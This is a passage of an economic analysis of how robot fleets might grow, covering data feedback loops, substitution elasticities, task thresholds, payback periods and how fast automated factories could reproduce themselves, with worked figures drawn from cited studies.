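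For Waymo's driving models, the best model size grows 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. If the training law holds and cost is proportional to model size times the amount of data, the exponent on data must be 1.5 times the exponent on model size. This gives only the ratio of the exponents, and σ also depends on their values. With exponents of 0.2 on model size and 0.3 on data, σ would be between 0.77 and 0.83. With 0.4 and 0.6, it would be between 0.63 and 0.71.

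A low exponent implies slow learning, but it also means that a shortage of either data or model size is a weaker bottleneck. If the exponent of 0.08 from the AgiBot pretraining tests applied to both model size and data, σ would be 0.93, and an infinitely large model would help as much as increasing both model size and data 5,800-fold. This is only an illustration, because the exponent came from task scores at a single model size.

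The exponents may also change. *RoboJEPA* (2026) studies world models, which predict how a scene will change when a robot makes a given movement. In a test on recordings from a real robot and from simulation, a power law whose exponent shifts with compute predicted the errors of larger models two to three times as accurately as one with a constant exponent. If the exponents for data and model size shift in the same way, σ will change too.

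Companies may be less free to choose their inputs than the formula assumes. According to *Mind to Hand*, the task or the base model usually determines the size of a robot's model. But compute can also help after training. Nie and colleagues point to research in which the robot generates several possible actions during a task and checks them before it moves. This can reduce mistakes without new recordings, though it requires more computing on every task.

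### Substitutes for fleet data

Simulation, video of people, world models and paid demonstrations can partly replace recordings from working robots. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) represents this with a replacement coefficient, the value of one unit of synthetic data relative to one unit of real data. If an hour in simulation is worth 2% of a real hour, a million simulated hours add as much as 20,000 real ones.

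A constant coefficient makes the two kinds of data perfect substitutes, which is optimistic. A simulator reproduces only the physics that its programmers put into it, so simulating more warehouses may add nothing about how wet cardboard bends. World models avoid this problem by learning the physics from recordings, but the recordings must include wet cardboard. *RoboJEPA* measures how accurately such models predict, but one cannot infer from a prediction error how many hours of real practice a model could replace.

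Recordings of people have been the most successful substitute for robot data so far. Generalist AI's GEN-1, whose base model learned only from such recordings, needed just a little robot data for each task. People may therefore supply nearly all of the training data, but a small amount of robot data, such as the corrected practice in *SOP*, remains hard to replace. Ordinary video of people is even cheaper, but it does not record how hard a hand grips.

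These substitutes change the feedback loop as well as capability. Let H be the useful data that arrives each day from other sources:

dD/dt = Rᵠ + H

A 1% larger fleet now raises the flow of useful new data by φ percent times the fleet's share of that flow. If the fleet supplies 5% of useful new data and φ is 1, the increase is only 0.05%.

Suppose a company that relied entirely on its fleet for data starts to buy 19 times as much data as the fleet records. Once the data stock is 20 times what it would have been, capability is 35% higher at β = 0.1. With γ at 1, the fleet also grows 35% faster at any given size. But the feedback is one-twentieth as strong, so at b = 0.3 a crowding exponent θ of 0.015 is enough to stop growth from accelerating, compared with 0.3 before.

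How long the feedback stays weak depends on what happens to H:

- If H stays constant while the fleet grows 20-fold, the fleet's share rises from 5% to 51%, and most of the feedback returns.
- If H grows at a steady rate h for outside reasons, such as cheaper simulation, and φb is below θ, the fleet eventually grows at the rate bh/θ. With b at 0.2, θ at 0.4 and h at 50% a year, that is 25% a year. Without the outside data, growth would have slowed toward zero.
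- If the company spends a fixed share of its robots' earnings on data, H rises with the fleet. The feedback then runs through money, even if the robots record nothing.

Because of this last case, an analyst who finds that fleet recordings are a small share of the data needs to know who pays for the rest before concluding that the loop is weak.

### Weak links

Even excellent robots may add little to an economy that still needs people for other work. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) calls the remaining tasks weak links because they limit total output when σ is below 1. Its model sets σ between tasks at 0.3.

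They derive a formula for the gain when machines become infinitely productive at work that accounts for a share s of costs, while everything else stays the same. Output rises by the factor

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so infinite productivity in software would raise total output by 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. For work worth a third of output, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be just under 20%. By the same formula, if robots became infinitely productive at physical work that accounts for 20% of costs, output would rise by 10% at σ = 0.3, 25% at σ = 0.5 and 95% at σ = 0.75.

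The evidence for 0.3 is indirect. One review of many studies estimates an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and other recent estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. They also note that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power became far more abundant, a pattern that an elasticity below 1 would produce.

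Automation still matters when there are weak links. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had done only the tasks they already did in 1950, at least 87% of US productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the growth came from moving more tasks to machines that improve quickly. The figure relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms had automated, and it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1.

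In their simulations of the future, which they call preliminary, growth also accelerates. If machines keep improving as they have across US business, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 if machines eventually do every task. If people always keep 3% of tasks, growth ends up at about 0.5% a year. In the slower simulation, the paths with and without full automation look the same for 75 years.

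In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Critics mostly dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

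### When a resource limit rules out blow-up

A weak link can also be a resource, such as electricity. Jafari and colleagues derive conditions under which such limits rule out blow-up. In their model, the rate at which an AI system improves depends on its capability and on compute, data and energy. Capability blows up if each 1% rise in it keeps raising that rate by more than 1%, counting both the direct effect and the effect of the extra resources it brings in.

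A resource that has reached its ceiling no longer responds to capability, so its contribution is zero. Suppose the direct effect is 0.6 and each of the three resources contributes 0.2. The total is 1.2, which is enough for blow-up. If the electricity supply stops growing and holds back compute too, the total falls to 0.8 and blow-up is impossible. A ceiling cannot prevent blow-up if the direct effect alone is above 1.

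The inputs in this model multiply together, so σ is 1 and more data can always make up for a shortage of electricity. If σ were below 1, the fixed electricity supply would eventually cancel the contribution of data as well, leaving only the direct effect of 0.6.

Jafari and colleagues also argue that capital can grow at most exponentially if lenders limit a company's borrowing in proportion to its capital. But they assume that each extra unit of capital adds less profit than the one before. In the fleet loop, more robots bring more data, which can make every robot more profitable, so their assumption leaves out this feedback.

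The proofs are only sketches, and one result appears to be wrong. Under that result, capability stays finite in a case where capital becomes infinite at a definite date, but the model's equations imply that capability also becomes infinite by that date.

The total could in principle be estimated from records of how fast a system improves at each level of capability, but this would take many measurements. Suppose noise gives the logarithm of the improvement rate a standard deviation of 0.3, and the logarithm of capability has a standard deviation of 0.5. By their formula, distinguishing a total of 1.1 from 1 with 95% confidence and 80% power would then take about 220 independent measurements, or 18 years at one a month.

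### Elasticities measured over small changes

Measured elasticities come from modest changes within existing ways of working, so they may not hold once companies redesign production. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this argument about AI research, noting that the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in the data behind such estimates, whereas a growth explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher because firms have had time to reorganise.

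When σ is close to 1, small differences in it have large effects. The table gives the largest possible increase in output when one of two equally weighted inputs grows without limit and the other stays fixed.

| σ | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Forethought considers values between 0.83 and 1 most likely for AI research. Researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better or find methods that need less compute, and only one of these has to work. In that range, the compute bottleneck would hardly matter until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold.

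Direct measurement has not settled the value of σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) compared spending on compute and researchers at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. σ was 2.58 when the paper measured compute as raw processing, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when it counted how many full-size training runs the compute could support. Relative to wages, raw processing became much cheaper, while full-size training runs became more expensive. The estimates are also rough, because they rest on 27 observations and assume that research always used a third as much compute as training.

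A robot company would face the same choice of units. Recordings might look easy to replace if the company measured them in hours, but much harder if it measured them by the number of new workplaces they covered.

The argument about redesign is weaker for robots than for software. Forethought itself says a washing-machine factory has much less to gain from optimising every step than AI research does. It also suggests that fast AI systems could reorganise research within days or weeks, whereas rebuilding warehouses takes years. Jones and Tonetti's model lets firms move tasks from people to machines as prices change, but growth in the model still accelerates slowly unless machines improve unusually fast.

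Some redesigns can also make robots more capable without a larger data stock. For example, a company could add a wrist camera like the one in Xu and colleagues' peg tests, or persuade its suppliers to ship boxes instead of floppy bags. Its fleet may then grow faster, although the data loop is no stronger.

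## Task thresholds and the demand for more capable robots

Demand for robots depends on thresholds. A warehouse manager, for example, buys a robot only if it is reliable, fast and cheap enough to replace the people or machines that already do the job. Improvements that leave the robot below that level add no sales, but a small improvement that takes it past the threshold can lead every warehouse with the same job to buy one. The growth models so far leave out these thresholds and assume that demand rises smoothly, by a few percent for each 1% increase in capability.

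### How errors add up over a job

If each step of a job succeeds independently with probability p, a job with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |

Suppose buyers need a 20-step job to succeed 95% of the time, which requires a success rate of about 99.7% per step. Improving from 90% to 99% per step cuts errors tenfold, but the job still fails almost one time in five, so nobody buys the robot. Improving from 99% to 99.7% then makes the robot reliable enough for all of these buyers. If failures fall with the 0.3 power of the data, as in an earlier example, the first improvement requires about 2,200 times as much data, and the second multiplies that amount by about 90.

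Errors add up less if the robot detects a failed step and tries again. With 99% success per attempt and one retry per step, the 20-step job succeeds 99.8% of the time. This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first and that the robot hasn't already broken the product.

Reliability is only one of the thresholds. ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, uses about a dozen humanoids to load parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that the robots succeed more than 98% of the time, but each loading cycle takes 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

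A robot can also start far below the threshold. Robotera's parcel robots handled about 100 items an hour when they first entered a real logistics centre and needed half a year of tuning to reach a skilled worker's 1,200, according to 虎嗅网's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

Matching a person may not be enough if another machine does the job better. The Robot Report, a trade publication, puts the best humanoid demonstrations at around 1,000 parcels an hour, compared with 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for specialised sorting robots.

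Some companies buy robots that are still below the threshold. UBTech, a Chinese humanoid maker, says its factory robots are 30–50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks (The Irish Times, *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, 2026). UBTech says manufacturers order them anyway because they fear falling behind competitors. It also expects recordings from these factories to improve later models. Such orders could start the data loop before the robots are worth their price, but they are weak evidence of how demand responds to capability.

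### A payback example

The stock-market filings of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, contain unusually detailed prices. 虎嗅网 reports that a Digit costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for set-up and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Agility assumes that it works 120 hours a week and replaces labour that costs $30.50 an hour, or about $190,000 a year. Agility's payback time of 1.1 years leaves out set-up and running costs. With both included and wages held constant, it is

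$220,000 / ($190,000 − $36,000) ≈ 1.4 years

This still assumes that Digit works as fast as a person and needs no help. The next table varies both assumptions, with supervisors also costing $30.50 an hour. Agility's figures cover five years of use, so the buyer loses money if payback takes longer than that.

| Robot's hourly output, relative to a worker | No supervision | One supervisor per 10 robots | One supervisor per 4 robots |
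|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 years | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 80% | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 3.7 years | Over 5 years | Over 5 years |
| 30% | Over 5 years | Over 5 years | Over 5 years |

If UBTech's robots had Digit's costs and one supervisor for every ten robots, raising their output from 30% to 50% of a worker's would not attract any buyer who wanted to break even. At 80%, which UBTech hopes to reach by 2027, the robots would pay for themselves in 2.3 years. A buyer who required payback within two years would need robots with 87% of a worker's output.

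A less reliable robot has a longer payback period because people spend more time fixing its failures. Suppose a robot works at 80% of a person's pace, does twenty 20-step jobs an hour, and a person needs six minutes to fix each failed job. At 99% success per step, the fixes take 22 minutes of every hour and payback takes 4.7 years. At 99.9%, the fixes take just over two minutes and payback takes two years.

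The robot also has to work long hours to pay for itself. On a single shift of 40 hours a week, even a Digit that matched a worker perfectly would save only about $27,000 a year and would not pay for itself in five years. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) contrasts an industry projection of $2 an hour with a cost near $51 an hour on one shift, taken from a public filing. Agility's lease terms are $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for set-up, according to the Arabic-language article *أول موظف لا يطلب راتبا ولا إجازة.. حلم الشركات يتحول إلى واقع* (خبرني). Over five years that is $535,000, which is also about $51 an hour at 40 hours a week, but $17 at 120.

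Robots in published pilots have worked far fewer hours than Agility assumes. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, a Figure robot worked just over 1,250 hours in eleven months, or less than 30 hours a week, and did only one task. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report on these trials, adds that nobody has publicly documented payback on a factory line.

AgiBot has proposed a measure that would fill part of this gap. It multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous working hours and by their output relative to a benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. The measure covers the work a robot delivers, but a buyer also needs to know the robot's price and the cost of human help.

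### Coverage as an S-curve

Task coverage, F, is the share of physical tasks that robots can do well and cheaply enough for buyers to use them. It rises as capability passes the threshold of one task after another. If most thresholds lie in a middle range, coverage follows an S-curve in the logarithm of capability:

F = 1/(1 + (A₀/A)ᵏ)

Here A₀ is the capability at which robots cover half of all tasks. The steepness k measures how closely the thresholds cluster (earlier sections used the same letter for the failure exponent). Raising coverage from 10% to 90% takes a 2.4-fold increase in capability when k is 5 and an 81-fold increase when k is 1.

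If every covered task employs the same number of robots, the demand elasticity ε is the percentage rise in coverage from a 1% rise in capability:

ε = k(1 − F)

The elasticity starts close to k and falls toward zero, because fewer and fewer tasks remain. When demand determines the size of the fleet, growth accelerates only while φβε is above 1. With no duplicate data (φ = 1), the condition is

βk(1 − F) > 1

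At β = 0.3 and k = 5, it stops holding when robots cover one third of tasks. The table shows a fleet with these values that initially grows at 50% a year. All rates are continuous. The model assumes that the robots supply all the data and never wear out.

| Coverage | Demand elasticity | Growth of the data stock | Growth of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 | 34% a year | 50% a year |
| 5% | 4.8 | 56% | 80% |
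| 17% | 4.2 | 77% | 96% |
| 33% | 3.3 | 83% | 83% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 79% | 59% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 33% | 5% |

Data and capability grow fastest at one third coverage. The fleet grows fastest earlier, at one sixth, because each further percent of capability brings in fewer new buyers. A manufacturer would therefore see orders slow while its robots were still improving faster every year.

These limits are sensitive to the inputs. If φ is 0.7, acceleration ends at about 5% coverage. If β is 0.1, the central estimate from robot experiments, k must exceed 10 for growth to accelerate at all. The limit is also lower if robots improve by working faster, since each task then needs fewer of them. If a 1% gain in speed cuts the number of robots per task by 1%, acceleration in the main example ends at 13% coverage instead of 33%.

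A smooth curve also leaves out the gaps between markets. Suppose the parcel-sorting market has all the robots it needs, and the next big market needs robots twice as capable. At β = 0.3, that takes ten times as much data. If the company has as much data as its present fleet records in three years, and the fleet no longer grows, the robots will need another 27 years to collect the rest. To get there sooner, the company would have to pay people for data or improve its robots in other ways.

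### How strongly buyers respond

No one appears to have measured k for robots. The closest evidence concerns computer vision, software that interprets images. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated what it would cost US firms to build vision systems for 414 tasks, such as checking products for defects, and compared this with the pay of the people who did them. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of that pay.

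If the systems delivered twice as much value, the share would rise only to 30%. An S-curve through these two points has a k of about 0.5 (this calculation is not in the paper). In another simulation, costs halve every year from 2022 and the share reaches 50% only in 2026, after a 16-fold fall in costs, which implies a k of about 0.4.

The curve is so flat because the same task is worth very different amounts to different firms. Checking ingredients at a bakery with five bakers costs about $14,000 a year in labour, far less than a custom vision system would cost. The largest firms could justify systems that cost over $100 million. A small firm can buy a single robot with a ready-made control model, so thresholds for robots may lie closer together and k may be higher.

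Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, updated this work and allowed firms to automate part of a task. When every firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks. When firms in the same narrowly defined industry share systems, the figure is 96.7%. Sharing raises coverage about ninefold even if the systems become no more capable. Robot makers can also share control models, but every site needs its own machines, and hardware makes up half of Digit's five-year cost.

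Partial automation could also make the steps in demand less abrupt. Li and colleagues find that the last few points of accuracy are disproportionately expensive, so it is often cheaper to leave the hardest cases to people. But the steps remain large, because among industries that choose partial automation when they share systems, the average system does 93% of the task.

For physical robots, the best evidence on demand comes from prices. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) used Japanese records from 1978 to 2017. Robot prices fell at different rates for different uses, such as welding and assembly, so they fell more in some industries than in others. A 1% lower price was associated with 1.54% more robots. This increase includes the effect of robots becoming able to do more tasks, as well as the effect of firms selling more output once their costs fell.

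If buyers value a 1% more capable robot as much as a 1% cheaper one, the Japanese result implies an ε of about 1.5. The table compares the β needed for growth to accelerate under each estimate, with φ set to 1.

| Basis | Demand elasticity ε | β needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Svanberg and colleagues, doubling the value of vision systems | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Adachi and colleagues, price of industrial robots | 1.5 | 0.65 |
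| Invented S-curve with k = 5, at 1% coverage | 5.0 | 0.2 |

The range suggested earlier for β was 0.05 to 0.3, so only the invented curve allows acceleration. Even with an elasticity of about 2.1, the upper end of the Japanese estimate's 95% confidence interval, acceleration would require a β of 0.47.

These comparisons are rough. The vision estimate measures the pay that systems could replace, not the number of systems that firms buy. The Japanese robots were mostly machines for fixed industrial uses, and a general-purpose robot that learned a new kind of work might attract many more buyers at once. But anyone who expects demand alone to sustain acceleration needs evidence of a much stronger response than either study found.

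### Whether demand runs out

Economists who study adoption task by task expect demand to come in waves. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises the work of Svanberg and colleagues, describes a first phase in which firms automate the tasks already worth automating. Adoption then slows until costs fall a lot or new business models spread the cost. Some experts think the capacity to build humanoids already exceeds demand because the robots have so few uses, according to *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* (Chan, 2026).

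In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) rejects the assumption that the amount of work is fixed. He argues that once AI can do the cognitive work that people do, robots can build factories, power plants and more robots, all of which would create more work for robots. Consumer demand would also take a long time to satisfy, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

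The S-curve model can represent both positions with one more parameter, ψ, the percentage rise in the amount of work available to robots when the fleet grows by 1%. The condition for acceleration then becomes

βk(1 − F) > 1 − ψ

If ψ is 0, the amount of work is fixed and the earlier limit of one third applies. If ψ is 0.5, acceleration can continue until robots cover two thirds of tasks. If ψ is 1, each new robot creates enough work for another, so demand no longer limits the fleet. Growth then depends on how fast robots and factories can make more robots and factories.

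Binder's position amounts to a ψ close to 1. ψ is probably close to 0 for today's robots, since a robot that sorts parcels does not create more parcels to sort. The Japanese data suggest a somewhat higher value for factory robots. Cheaper robots led manufacturers to produce more, and employment rose by 0.44% for each 1% fall in the robot price.

The financial return would push ψ upward if robots could do the work. In Binder's payback example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker and pays for itself in six weeks. The example leaves out set-up, maintenance and supervision, and the robot's price is less than a sixth of Digit's. Forethought starts from a $100,000 robot that does six times a worker's yearly output and calculates a payback time of about five months, excluding the cost of new factories. It expects that the first fully autonomous robots may specialise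 in making more robots, because that work would be so valuable.

The tasks that robots cannot do are the main difficulty for this argument. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other tasks could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This figure is cautious in assuming that no task can replace another, since the limit was 400-fold in the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. But the 20-fold figure also assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining task and are willing to move.

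ψ could approach 1 without robots covering the whole economy. Binder points out that childcare and legal work don't affect how fast factories can multiply, while construction, machining and assembly do. Robots are still below the threshold for some of that work. City News Service reports that humanoids are at least eight years away from wiring, welding, painting and polishing in car production. Fixed robot arms already weld cars, so humanoids' limits matter most in jobs such as wiring, where the parts are flexible and people still do much of the work by hand.

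## How fast robots and factories can reproduce themselves

If robots could do all the work of making more robots, the fleet's growth would depend on how quickly machines can build more machines. No economy works that way yet, but researchers can estimate how fast one could grow from official statistics on what industries buy and own.

### A two-industry example

In a hypothetical economy with only mills and workshops, each machine in a mill makes three tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a workshop turns two tonnes of the previous year's steel into one new machine a year. Machines never wear out and need no operators.

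The economy starts with 100 machines and 100 tonnes of steel. Fifty machines use all the steel to build 50 more machines, while the other 50 make 150 tonnes of new steel. The second year starts with 150 machines and 150 tonnes, and the third with 225 of each. The economy keeps growing at 50% a year without any new inventions, because every new machine helps to make the next ones.

The von Neumann model mentioned earlier finds the highest growth rate that an economy of this kind can sustain. As *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains, each way of dividing up the machines gives every good a ratio of output to input, and the best division makes the lowest of these ratios as high as possible. According to *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012), the same mathematics can describe the metabolism of bacteria.

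Here the fastest sustained growth comes from putting half the machines in the workshops and half in the mills, which multiplies the number of machines by 1.5 each year. If 60 of every 100 machines worked in the workshops, the number of machines could rise by 60% in a year, but the mills would only just replace the steel used, so growth could not continue at that rate. With 40 in the workshops, the number of machines would rise by only 40% and unused steel would pile up.

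A fixed workforce would stop this growth. If every machine needed an operator and the country had 150 operators, the 151st machine would add nothing to output. If robots replaced the operators, the economy could build more robots along with more machines, so the workforce would no longer be fixed.

### Estimates from factory output and robot earnings

Forethought made two rough estimates of how fast robots could double in number if AI directed them and the hardware were no better than today's. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 and used $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Forethought's note gives both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio but must be a mistake, because private equipment and buildings across the whole US economy are worth about $27 trillion in the official data behind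 *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series by Damon Binder.

Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of about two years, assuming simple rather than compound growth. If new machines started producing at once, doubling would take about 1.4 years, or 1.8 if a tenth of all machines wore out each year (neither figure is Forethought's). Forethought adjusts the two-year estimate for several factors. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and wages make up roughly half the cost of producing machinery, but automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI could raise output two- to fourfold. With these adjustments, the doubling time is a year or less.

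The second estimate starts from the five-month payback time described earlier, for a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year. That price assumes that the cost of each factory is spread over many years of production. If it is normally spread over ten years but the fleet has to double in one, the factory cost per robot is ten times as high. Building a factory in weeks, if possible at all, would also cost far more than building it in a year or two.

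These penalties shrink as growth slows. With a two-year doubling time, factory costs per robot are five times as high, but in two years the robot earns nearly five times its price. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it back to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. It gives this method less weight than the first. After considering real-world conditions, it gives a looser range of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

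*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates a payback time of six months using similar reasoning. It adds that the fleet could grow faster than its own earnings allow, because outside investors would pay for more robots until the market was saturated. With that funding, the fleet could grow as fast as factories could build robots.

### An estimate for the whole supply chain

Both of Forethought's methods leave out much of the supply chain. A robot factory needs steel, steel mills need ore and electricity, and those need mines and power stations. Binder uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The technical series uses the 398 categories that the tables list as both products and industries.

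In an economy that reinvests everything, output has to cover materials, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment:

x = Mx + Wx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry, and g is the growth rate. M gives the materials that each industry uses per dollar of its output, W the replacements, and K the equipment and buildings. The growth rate is highest in the one mix of industries that lets everything grow at the same rate, as machines and steel did in the example.

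The table shows how the doubling time changes as the model becomes more realistic. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it. The times follow from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

| Step | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time with plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing replace labour at a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
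| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New equipment waits a month and new buildings six months before use | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Households consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Binder's essay gives a doubling time of 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output. That figure seems to exclude construction delays and costlier resources, since the rates in the table that include both imply a doubling time of a little over two years.

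Such rapid growth comes mainly from reinvestment. People now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there would be no workers to staff them. In the fastest-growing automated economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to almost 20%. Robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output.

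In the technical series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips lengthens the doubling time at today's operating hours from 1.2 to 2.1 years, although Binder writes in the essay that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. The central case assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces about four workers, so the robot costs roughly $0.11 per dollar of yearly wages it replaces. By Agility's own assumptions, its Digit robot costs about $1.05 per dollar of yearly wages, which is closer to the tenfold case than to the central one.

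### Getting to the maximum rate

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth. The mills and workshops would have the same problem if they started with 100 machines but only 20 tonnes of steel, because they could build just ten machines in the first year. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition to the right mix while keeping consumption at or above today's level. Energy is the slowest of the essential industries to expand. With plausible delays and savings, its output takes four to five years to double. The second doubling takes about half as long, because by then the economy is close to its fastest-growing mix.

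In the third part, production methods can change without new technology. An automated economy would not need offices, and it could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. It could also bring back old methods. A 1947 steel mill needs many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which is an advantage when robot labour is cheap. Together these changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, though Binder calls several of them uncertain.

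At that speed, construction delays become a much bigger obstacle. Suppose that machines would grow at a rate p if they started work immediately, but each takes τ years to install. The growth rate is then

g = p·e^(−gτ)

With a half-year delay between ordering a machine and putting it to work, a productivity p of 0.8 gives a growth rate of 0.59 a year. If machines became ten times as productive, the rate would rise only fourfold, to 2.4, because a faster-growing economy expands more during the delay, so each new machine adds a smaller percentage to it.

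### How fast people could scale up robot production

Until robots can do most of the work in their own supply chain, people will have to build the factories. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work while ordinary engineers and workers still ran production.

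Building a new factory would take 6 to 9 months in China at best, and more often 10 to 12. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although a US car plant can switch to a new product in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's Texas factory. Building those plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. These are small numbers for a large economy, so replacing the people in those plants with robots would not remove the main limits on growth.

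The tightest limit on humanoid production is the supply of precision reducers, gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs four. Either supply would allow at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, around 30 times the 2025 output, if no other industry bought any reducers. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. The supply of torque sensors would allow about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and cameras are too plentiful to limit production.

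Denain and Rivière also looked at how quickly manufacturers responded to past surges in demand. An annual multiplier of 2 means production doubles each year.

| Case | Annual multiplier before | Annual multiplier after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
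| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 times, from the cases they consider most comparable. This excludes both the fastest response, synthetic rubber, and the slowest, drones. If robot production were already doubling every year, such a shock would shorten the doubling time to about six to eight months.

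If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million if reducer makers expanded aggressively. They expect robots that build robots to become crucial later but mostly leave them out of these estimates.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch's study is about how soon today's economy could produce large numbers of robots. Binder's maximum growth rate applies to an economy that has already automated its supply chain and shifted toward heavy industry. A low forecast for 2030 is therefore compatible with a one-year doubling time later, and that doubling time is little help in predicting how many robots there will be in 2030.

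A small industry can also grow faster than a self-reproducing economy could, because it draws on the output of other industries. Ten million robots at $30,000 each would cost $300 billion, about 1% of the value of private equipment and buildings in the United States. Robot makers could double production every six months for some time by buying steel, motors and electricity from industries that hardly grow. Once they used a large share of those supplies, they could not keep growing faster than their suppliers. Rapid growth in robot sales today is therefore not evidence that robots are close to reproducing themselves.

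The materials for a factory arrive gradually, so on average they wait about half the construction time before they become productive. If plants run around the clock and equipment waits just over a month, combining Epoch's construction times with Binder's model gives a doubling time of about 1.0 years for factories that take six months to build and about 1.2 years for those that take two years. Slow construction therefore matters most at the start, because growth can't begin until the first factories are finished.

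### Cheaper hardware and the data loop

Growth accelerates if manufacturing experience also makes the machines cheaper. Forethought reasons that halving the cost of robots and other machinery doubles their growth rate. Based on experience in other industries, it expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the cost halves.

The data loop in the earlier model was much weaker. The table compares the two feedbacks for a fleet that initially doubles in one year, assuming no crowding, duplication or delays. The blow-up times are calculated for illustration.

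| Source of acceleration | Fleet doublings before the growth rate doubles | Years until blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Data, b = 0.1 | 11 | 16 |
| Data, b = 0.3 | 4.3 | 6 |
| Hardware, slow learning | 5 | 7 |
| Hardware, same learning as the whole economy | 3 | 4.3 |
| Hardware, fast learning | 1 | 1.4 |
| Hardware as in the whole economy, plus data with b = 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

With the central estimate for β and a γ of 1, b is 0.1. It would have to be 0.25 to match even the slow hardware case, and 0.5 to match learning at the rate of the whole economy. If both feedbacks operate, most of the acceleration comes from cheaper hardware.

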